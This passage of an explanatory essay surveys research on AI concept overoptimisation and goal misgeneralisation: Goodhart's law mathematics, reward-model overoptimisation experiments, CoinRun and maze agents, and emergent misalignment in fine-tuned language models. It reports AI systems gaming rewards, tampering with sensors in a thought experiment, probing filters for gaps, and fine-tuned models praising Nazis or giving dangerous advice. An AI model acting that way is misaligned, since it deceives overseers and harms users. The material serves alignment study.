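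## Does a learned concept stay accurate when an AI optimises for it?

In most tests so far, researchers chose the cases that a model judged, but an AI that pursues a concept chooses the cases itself. If its task is to promote well-being, it compares many plans and carries out one that its concept of well-being scores highly, which may be a plan nobody has considered. Its concept could match people's in nearly every ordinary situation and still be wrong about that plan. Overoptimisation means optimising a learned score so far that the thing it is meant to measure gets worse. People who study AI risk disagree about how serious this problem is for a system whose concept of human values is roughly right.

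### Faces and values

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. He thought that if a description of what people want was complete except for a single component, a powerful AI that followed it could create a future with almost nothing of worth. If the description left out boredom, for instance, the AI might repeat one perfect moment forever.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that the argument for the fragility of value only shows that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks human. But neural networks that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Grace showed eight portraits from a website of computer-generated faces, without picking the best ones, and all of them looked like ordinary people, though she had once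 seen a generated face made of neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. A network learns from examples, so Grace expects it to make smaller mistakes.

Grace also describes a distance $d$ between the values an AI learns and the values its trainers wanted. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different values depending on how her reflection went, so $d$ doesn't have to be zero for the AI to be as acceptable as another human. People also learn their values partly from examples, which suggests that $d$ could be about as large as the differences between people, and more data would shrink it. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share its trainers' values, since its real values could be almost anything. Otherwise, she does not know how to describe values that are close enough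 to ours to come out of extensive training and yet disastrous to pursue.

### The typical face and the most face-like face

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, replied that he would be impressed when the image a network rated as most face-like looked human. Grace's portraits are samples from a generator, and generating an ordinary face is a different task from finding the highest-scoring image. One common kind of face generator is trained alongside a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs. Soares wanted to know what would happen if someone searched for the image that a network such as the discriminator scored highest.

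One of Grace's defenders thought this was the wrong test, because nobody uses face networks that way. He suggested setting all of a generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and this produced a normal face. But an agent with a goal is not usually looking for the most probable thing. Someone who wants to write a very good essay would not want the most probable essay, which another participant pointed out would be a single word, or the same word repeated.

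A small example shows why the typical face and the top-scoring face can differ. Suppose a network judges pictures by one feature, the combined width of the eyes $e$ as a percentage of the width of the face. A typical face has $e = 40$, and a typical picture of something else has $e = 0$. A measure of typicality, such as $-(e-40)^2$, is highest at 40 and falls on both sides. But a network that learns to separate faces from other things may compare the distances to the two prototypes:

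$$(e-0)^2 - (e-40)^2 = 80e - 1600.$$

This gives 1,600 for the typical face, 3,200 for a face with eyes 50% wider, and 6,400 for one whose eyes take up its entire width. As with the heating system, the score keeps rising beyond the prototype, because each step away from the prototype also leads further from things that aren't faces. A developer could correct this one feature by adding pictures of huge-eyed faces to the training data and labelling them "not a face", but a real network has thousands of other features for a search to exploit.

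Human concepts might also become inaccurate under such a search. Nobody knows which image would most strongly excite the brain's face-detecting circuits, and one participant expected it to look quite monstrous. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that image generators produce reasonable pictures when asked for a maximally cat-like image, but that a direct search for the highest classifier score might turn out differently. The essay leaves open which is the fairer test. Soares's objection therefore shows that a concept can be good enough for recognising faces without being safe to maximise, but not that a network's concept of a face is worse than ours.

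### Mistakes that people cannot see

Faces also differ from values in how well people can judge them. After discussing Grace's essay with the forecaster Ege Erdil, Ronny Fernandez came to agree that people judge pictures of faces almost flawlessly, while an outcome can look like a success to everyone and still be a failure. Suppose an AI has to keep a diamond in a room, and people reward it when the camera shows the diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, people will reward the AI even though the diamond is gone. More labels based on the camera image would only make the AI better at predicting what people approve of.

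Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, but he did not find her reasons convincing. A face generator that fails once in a million pictures harms nobody, and its developers can use each failure to learn what to fix. If a system's decisions can do unlimited damage, a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, and its developers may get no chance to learn from a failure.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who wrote a detailed response to Grace, pointed out that a difference between two sets of values can be small in more than one sense. Let $U$ be the true value of each state of the world and $U'$ the learned value, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state. If $s^*$ is the truly best state and $s'$ the state that the AI rates highest, then

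$$U(s') \;\ge\; U'(s') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The AI loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it searches. Grace is right about errors of this kind, which may include most of the differences between decent people. Jenner and Treutlein were more worried about a concept that is almost exact in ordinary situations but badly wrong in a few others, such as when the AI has tampered with the sensors. If a concept is exact in 999,999 states out of a million and overrates the last one by 100, its average error is only 0.0001, but a search for the highest score may well end at that state.

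Yudkowsky has since described his own worry in similar terms. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* quotes him as no longer expecting a near miss in which an AI cares about love and happiness but not about music. He instead expects some of its values to be roughly right in training but to have their maximum somewhere very different. The essay accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would probably go badly, but it calls the arguments for this underdeveloped. These arguments also seem to imply that people with slightly different values would create worthless worlds for one another. And they do not apply to every set of values. They are weaker for an agent that mainly wants to prevent one thing, such as suffering, or one that gives some weight to what others value.

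### True value plus error

How much a search suffers from errors depends on how often large errors occur. Let a plan's score be $S = V + E$, where $V$ is its true value and $E$ is the error. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. If all we know is that a plan scored $s$, nothing distinguishes the value from the error, so the two must have the same expected size. They also have to add up to $s$. Hence

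$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 random plans will then have an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. For a million plans, these averages rise to about 6.9 and 3.4. An AI that takes its scores literally will therefore expect about twice the value it gets, on average, but it will still find better plans by searching more of them.

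Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a more general result. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the true value has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$, and their covariance is $c$, then for high thresholds $s$

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S > s] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,s.$$

With $a = b$ and $c = 0$, this is again half the score. If the error has four times the variance of the value, it is a fifth. The lemma assumes that the true value varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Without this assumption, the fraction can be negative. For normal variables with $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, it is −1/4, so higher-scoring plans are worse on average. This could happen if the labels were most inflated for harmful plans.

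The normal distribution also makes extreme errors very rare. An error distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer only slowly as their size increases. Suppose that $V$ is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability $0.01/x^2$. Most errors are now tiny, and one in 10,000 exceeds 10. If an AI picks a plan at random from those above a threshold, it does about this well:

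| Score above | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

A plan with a score of 3 is probably good, but one with a score above 10 almost certainly has a huge error, because the chance of a true value above 10 is only about 1 in $10^{23}$. A plan's quality therefore hardly affects whether it gets one of the highest scores, and the average true value of the top-scoring plans falls back towards 0, the average for all plans. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens whenever the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. They also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the true value of the selected plans can rise without limit.

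*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. The table shows that even independent errors can undo an earlier gain. If large errors mostly occur where the true value is low, the result can be worse than not choosing at all. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which no plan has a true value below 0 and the average true value is 1. For one choice of parameters, plans that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025.

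Whether "no better than average" would be a disaster depends on which plans make up the average. For a language model, an average answer is one it would have given anyway. An average plan could be much worse if the agent can rearrange the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two robots that know nothing about human preferences. One moves its joints at random, falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen reward, so it may change the world beyond recognition.

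In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also suggest a way to measure the damage. They compare the baseline value, which is how well things would go if nobody deployed the agent, with the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The closer an agent brings the world to the orthogonal value, the more it has undone of what people have achieved. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might leave the world at 99.99, while an agent that leaves it at 10 has destroyed 90% of the difference.

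### Experiments with reward models

Developers of language models routinely optimise for learned concepts. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then adjust the language model to earn high scores from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization (2022)* established the standard way to study what goes wrong. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people to label the training data for a proxy reward model. They then optimised answers for the proxy and checked the answers' gold scores, which rose at first and eventually fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

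They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $K$, which is 0 if the answers have the same distribution as before and grows as they become less like the original model's. For best-of-$n$ it is conventionally

$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

so choosing the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a divergence of about 8. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the answers and to spoil them. Larger language models gained less from the process, but they overoptimised by a similar amount.

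In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with current models to find out how much more data would help. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of selection could achieve. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99% of the variation, while one proportional to $M$ explained only 57%. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

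Their theory gives a reason for the slow growth. If the gold scores of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of them is relevant to any given prompt, the average gain can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Developers should therefore let $K$ grow in step with $\ln M$. To double a gain proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, they would have to raise $M$ to the fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

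So $d$ does shrink with more data, as Grace remarked, but the benefit comes very slowly if someone optimises the concept. The exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ without the square root fitted almost equally well, and the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. The gold model is also a neural network, so the experiment measures disagreement between two networks and cannot detect mistakes they share.

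Newer training methods have not removed the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* reports a similar decline at high divergence for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It reports the same for selection among finished answers.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings from a chat model. The scores for the chat model's strings looked roughly normally distributed, while one test on the random strings was ambiguous. They also ran an adversarial search, which changes a text piece by piece to raise its score, and found that it could raise the score, but not by much. The best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33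 for the chat model's own output, and was so unnatural that the chat model would almost never have written it.

These results suggest that those reward models' errors had light tails, which would help explain why moderate optimisation works so well in practice. The results don't show that errors stay small everywhere. Image classifiers, for example, can misclassify an ordinary photograph after small changes that people would ignore. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails and that real errors are probably not independent of the true value.

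### Optimising less

The simplest remedy is to stop searching early. In the table above, an AI that accepts any plan with a score above 3 does eleven times as well as one that accepts only plans that score 10. Marklund and colleagues call the general result Goldilocks' Law. They prove that if the designer limits the optimisation by the right amount, which the theorem does not specify, even a reward function with very little information about what people want can lead to better results than having no agent.

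Without such a limit, they argue, a safe reward function would need an enormous amount of information. Their lower bound is

$$\text{information needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \times D,$$

where $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. $D$ depends on how much the safe level of value exceeds what the agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal. If that level is 0.5, the unrelated goal yields about 0.01 and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, roughly the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be much larger, because a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and the designer would have to allow for millions or billions of them.

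The bound assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. Grace's argument assumes the opposite, since a network that has seen some faces can recognise others. A second theorem assumes the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between them. It is still an open question whether human values are more like that or more like faces.

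Developers usually limit optimisation by penalising a model for diverging from the original. This works well if scores have light tails. When scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a model must diverge by at least 50 to raise its average score by 10. With the heavy-tailed scores in the table, it could get the same increase if one in every 100,000 of its answers scored a million. The divergence would be only about 0.0002, so the penalty would hardly discourage it.

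Capping the score of each answer prevents this trick, because no single answer can then outweigh all the others. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the average score would not work as well, since a model near the cap does best by diverging as little as possible from the original, and so hardly improves. A cap on each answer still has to be set at the right level. If every score above 10 counts as 10, the AI treats those plans as equally good, and a random choice among them has an average true value of 0.2. With a cap of 3, the average true value would be 2.2. But the designer can only find the right level if she can measure the true value of some high-scoring plans.

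A developer could also have the AI sample from the plans that people would make, much as a face generator samples faces, instead of searching for the highest-scoring plan. Jenner and Treutlein object that this yields human performance at best, because there are no examples of superhuman plans to imitate. A developer who wants to cure a disease that no doctor can cure needs a better plan than a typical doctor's. She could sample 1,000 typical plans and pick the best, but she would then be optimising again, although far less than if the AI searched all possible plans.

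*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests using some concepts as filters. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest thing she could say. An AI that treated honesty or obedience this way would mostly need to classify unfamiliar actions correctly, which is easier than finding an action that maximises the concept. According to the essay, an AI with a strong goal may still look for gaps in the filter. If the filter wrongly passes one forbidden plan in 1,000, and the AI finds 10,000 forbidden plans that would serve its goal better than any permitted one, about ten of them will get through.

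Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questions whether a capable agent would look for such gaps in its own values, because he doubts that an agent with values tries to maximise the output of its own concepts. Someone who wants a good relationship might be very tempted by the partner who would most strongly activate her concept of one, but she wouldn't go looking for that person, because she wants the relationship and not the activation. Turner argues that an AI's concepts can likewise guide its choices without having to withstand a search for their highest score, and that an agent has a reason to fool a grader only if its designer built it to satisfy that grader.

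This is a good objection to the assumption that every agent maximises a score, but it applies less well to training. In the best-of-$n$ experiments, the language model wrote its answers as usual, and a simple program kept the one the proxy scored highest. Errors still accumulated, because selection favours whatever scores well, even if no agent is trying to get a high score. Turner's argument may therefore hold for an agent that already has good values, but the agent's developers still have to give it those values without selecting for mistakes in their own measurements.

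### Does a blurred boundary help?

Graded membership runs from 0 to 1, and this cap has one advantage, which is that it limits how much an AI can gain from a small chance of an extreme score. Suppose the raw score before the logistic function is $z$, and an AI can choose between a plan that guarantees $z = 4.6$ and a gamble with a 1% chance of $z = 1{,}000$ and otherwise $z = 0$. If it maximises average $z$, it will take the gamble, which has an average $z$ of 10. If it maximises average membership, it will choose the safe plan, which has an average membership of 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for the gamble.

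However, the cap causes this, not the blur. A concept with a sharp boundary also has a cap, since it gives every member 1 and everything else 0. When the AI faces no gamble, the logistic function does not even change its choice, because the plan with the highest $z$ also has the highest membership, so the huge-eyed face would still beat the ordinary one.

Using a graded concept can worsen the errors that optimisation causes. If an AI has a yes-or-no concept of a face, it has no reason to go further once it has produced one. With a graded concept, it can always raise the score a little, for example from 0.98 to 0.99, and this may lead it away from ordinary faces and towards cases where the concept is wrong. A concept that measured typicality would keep the AI closer to ordinary faces, but it would also penalise a good plan for being unusual.

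Degrees of membership are more useful in a filter. A designer can require a membership of at least 0.9 in "harmless" before the AI acts, and have it refer anything lower to a person. This keeps the AI from acting on borderline cases, such as the room locked for 35 minutes. But if the AI learned "harmless" from what the camera shows, a plan to put a photograph in front of the camera could score close to 1 and pass the filter.

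## Why do agents learn the wrong goal even when the right concept is clear?

A photograph in front of a camera can fool a system whose concept of harm is wrong in unusual cases. But agents have also learned the wrong goal in tasks with coins, keys and apples, which are clear concepts that a simple program can tell apart. In the experiments that established goal misgeneralisation, the reward was also correct, but it didn't determine which of several clear things the agent would pursue later.

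### Coins, keys and shields

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at going for displaced coins during testing, and more such levels improved it further. The coins looked the same as before. These levels helped because running to the end no longer guaranteed the reward.

The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. After training with the coin always at the end of the level, the two had learned different proxies. The critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped there, but the agent ran on through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

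An agent can learn to follow a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly. In another game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was moved in the test, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner. The corner now only roughly predicted where the cheese was, but the agents kept using it until the region was quite large.

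In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the key icons in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned this proxy partly because it could make progress on collecting keys more often than on the real goal of opening chests.

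Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure just by running an agent in longer games than it was trained on. The agent gained points for apples and lost points when a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so shields were worth collecting. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields in 200-step games after it had destroyed the monsters, and it ate fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer games. The 25-step agent's training contained the information it needed, since it earned points for apples and never for shields. Agents trained on 100-step games learned the right priorities.

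Shah and colleagues also found a case that involved no reinforcement learning, in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples of sums, each with two unknown quantities, in which the model asks for each unknown and then gives the answer. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it often asked what 6 was. The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering".

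Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the failure, so these provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice. The examples also don't show which of the available goals an agent will learn.

### Which feature becomes the goal

To answer that question, Brown and Young trained 298 agents. Each agent moved around small random mazes and received a reward for reaching an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, for 3 million steps per goal. For 190 agents, the mazes also contained a second object during at least part of the training, which had no effect on the reward.

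Brown and Young tested every agent on pairs of objects, including objects in a new colour and in two new shapes. They ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object the agent reached first. Training had given the agents almost no guidance on these choices, so their behaviour might have been erratic.

They did not. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating, and assumed that

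$$P(\text{A over B}) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences about things their training had never asked them to compare.

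Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the type of network they used, which other researchers have also found to favour shape. But agents don't always prefer shape. After training on a yellow line, Langosco and colleagues' agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on the particular shapes, colours and network, and a designer can't predict it from the reward.

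Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses was still drawn to blue things and to diamonds, although the later training rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the old preference made it harder to learn a new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but it never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on red crosses. It could already find many of its new goals by going for red, so it had less to learn. In some cases of this kind, the agent's reward did not drop when the goal changed.

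### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that describes an agent's preferences by ten numbers, $w$, one for each colour and shape. If $\phi$ lists the features of an object, the agent values the object at $\phi \cdot S w$. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents and determines how strongly training on one feature affects that feature and others. For training without a second object in the maze, carried on until it has no further effect, the model gives

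$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi,$$

where $\phi$ now describes the goal object. The top of the fraction is the gap between the goal's present value and a fixed target, $1/\tau$. Training closes this gap and then stops. It spreads the increase over the goal's features, with more going to the more salient ones, and some of it spills over to features that the network partly confuses with them.

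Many settings of $w$ reach the target. If the target is 1, a red cross reaches it when red and the cross are each worth 0.5, or when red is worth 1 and the cross 0. These settings form a flat surface, and training projects $w$ onto it, meaning that it moves $w$ to the nearest point on the surface. Every point there earns the same reward, so the agent's final preferences depend on where $w$ started. Training on another goal then projects $w$ from its new position onto a different surface.

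The values in this table come from putting Brown and Young's fitted numbers into the formula, with every value starting at 0 and a target of 1.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamonds | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The agents in the top and bottom rows both value a red cross at exactly 1, so they would look equally well trained to a developer who saw only their rewards. But given a blue cross and a red ring, the top agent would tend to choose the cross and the bottom agent the ring. The bottom agent also values a red diamond at 1.17, more than the red cross it trained on most recently.

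The model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted which object an agent preferred in 79% to 88% of the clear cases, depending on how one counts runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the most recent goal did much worse, but one that used all the goals and ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order has a real but fairly small effect overall. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which might not be true for more complex goals.

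### When training cannot separate two goals

Brown and Young's agents favoured particular features. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concerns what can happen if a training method has no such bias. Suppose an agent has to say whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers without making any mistakes during training. The agent could be aiming to say whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. These goals differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training contains no such code.

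To prove this, let $U$ be the intended goal and $\tilde U$ the other goal, and suppose that exactly the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation.

1. Imagine an agent that does what is best for $U$ in training and what is best for $\tilde U$ everywhere else.
2. It gets the highest possible reward in training.
3. A method that may return any agent with the highest possible reward may therefore return this one.
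4. In some new situation, everything that is best for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$, so the agent misgeneralises there.

The lemma shows only that training may fail. Its proof assumes that the training method does not distinguish between agents with perfect scores, but real methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others. Developers can hope that a network's biases lead it to the intended goal, but in CoinRun they led it to run to the right instead. Developers can also add training situations in which the intended goal and the wrong one require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that even rare situations of this kind can be enough, provided that training minimises the agent's worst shortfall in any level instead of maximising its average reward.

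Earlier work that the paper cites shows that an agent as capable as the one in the proof must have learned how its environment works. It may know exactly which pieces of code are faulty and which of those the engineer would approve. Giving it a better concept of correctness would not change any step of the argument.

### Language models

A language model has learned many concepts before anyone trains it to behave in a particular way, so it is a better test case than an agent that starts from nothing. Researchers have mostly used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

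The best-known result is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code when users asked for ordinary programming help. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The training examples left the goal as underspecified as in CoinRun, because they fitted both "write insecure code" and something much broader, such as "be the kind of assistant that harms its users". Unlike in CoinRun, the examples were themselves bad, so the wrong goal did not come from correct feedback.

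In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on recipes that were mostly good, but 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The recipes were consistent with being harmful everywhere, only with fish, or in anything to do with the sea, and the model learned something close to the last of these.

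The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were misaligned when the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code. Models fine-tuned on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code also looked safe in the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code.

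Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured amount of misalignment also changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper describes why the effects of narrow training spread so widely as an open question.

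An agent may learn the wrong goal partly because of what it was like before training on that goal. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. The model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Similarly, in the mazes, an agent's earlier values influenced what it learned from a new goal.

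Odd generalisation has also occurred in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality if the user chose it, and the reward for this favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward was flawed, so OpenAI had partly trained for the habit by mistake. But it had applied the reward only to answers with the Nerdy personality, and during training, mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI suspects that the habit spread further because the models' own answers were later used as training data.

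Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, designed an experiment that shows training selecting a goal. They labelled the same multiple-choice questions either A or B, and taught a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. At first the model imitated each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label. They then rewarded it for correct answers to A questions only. Its accuracy on A questions rose to 63%, and its accuracy on B questions fell to zero. The model could still answer the B questions, since they were the same as the A questions, but training had made it always imitate Alice, who refuses them.

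Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised version, in which a model follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$ and training changes only these probabilities. Policies that earn less than the best one die out. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the maximum reward $r^*$, and the current average reward is $\bar R$, their relative weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)\,(r^* - \bar R).$$

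This is positive whenever $w_i$ is larger than $w_j$ and the average reward is still below the maximum. Suppose an untrained agent runs to the right-hand end in 20% of its attempts, goes for the coin in 10%, and fails in the rest. Training will then increase the two-to-one ratio, although both policies earn the same reward. The lemma does not determine which of two equally rewarded goals an agent will learn, but in this model training favours the one the agent pursued more often at the start.

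Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the two characters into the model, and they don't claim that natural failures look like this. But their experiment shows that a model can lose all its accuracy on a task while still being able to do it.

### Is it really misgeneralisation?

Some people think "misgeneralisation" is a misleading name for the problem. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an online essay, imagines two AIs that tell jokes and buy people flowers in training. One cares about making people happy but has the wrong concept of happiness, and once it is capable enough, it locks everyone in cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other never cared about happiness. It behaved well because of a balance between several other goals, such as desires for energy and memory, and that balance changes in new circumstances.

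The essay finds the word "misgeneralisation" misleading in both cases, but more so for the AI with several goals, such as energy and memory, because a system can't misgeneralise a concept it never pursued. Natural selection favoured primates that passed on their genes, and some of their descendants invented condoms. They hadn't misgeneralised a concept of genetic fitness, because they had never been aiming at fitness. The distinction matters because the AI with the opiates needs a better concept of happiness, whereas the AI that wants energy and memory needs to start caring about happiness at all.

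Readers who defended the term replied that it describes a system's behaviour, not its inner aims, as it does in Shah and colleagues' definition. A programmer can say that her software did the wrong thing without believing that it intended to do the right thing. Another reader thought the opiates example was not misgeneralisation in any sense, because if the training had rewarded the AI for making people happy and opiates would have earned that reward, the reward itself was wrong.

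The maze experiments partly support the essay. An agent trained on red crosses behaved roughly as if it had separate attractions to red and to crosses, which coincided in training. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic relied on different proxies. Yet Brown and Young's agents were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted most of their choices, so consistent behaviour does not show that an agent has a single goal. "Misgeneralisation" is a reasonable name for what these agents did, but it is misleading if it suggests that one of their concepts was wrong.

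Behaviour can be just as hard to interpret in a language model. OpenAI discusses a test in which researchers train a model to believe that the program grading its code prefers a certain style. If the model then writes in that style, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have concluded that users like the style, or the training may simply have made the style more salient. OpenAI therefore uses cases where the grader's preferences conflict with those of the user or the company, so that the model has to choose between them.

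### What better concepts could change

Better concepts would help the AI that confuses happiness with opiates. They would also help an agent that can't distinguish its intended goal from the surroundings, since it can't pursue coins it doesn't detect. The CoinRun agent learned its visual features from scratch, and its critic hardly responded to coins. An agent that already recognised coins might have learned "get the coin" more easily.

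In Brown and Young's model, if the network responded twice as strongly to crosses (represented by doubling the cross's similarity to itself), training on red crosses would give the cross 81% of the goal's value instead of 67%, leaving 19% for red. This clearer concept of a cross would help only if the designers wanted crosses, and would make the agent worse if they wanted red things.

However good its concepts are, an agent can't tell which of two things its reward was for if the two always occurred together. The agent with the shields had earned points for apples, and the model that played Alice refused questions that it usually got right under the other label. In CoinRun and in the game with the monsters, it helped to train the agent in situations where the two goals required different actions. A designer who wants her agent to pursue red things rather than crosses has to put it in some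 mazes with a red ring and a blue cross, and reward it for reaching the ring.

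## What is concept extrapolation?

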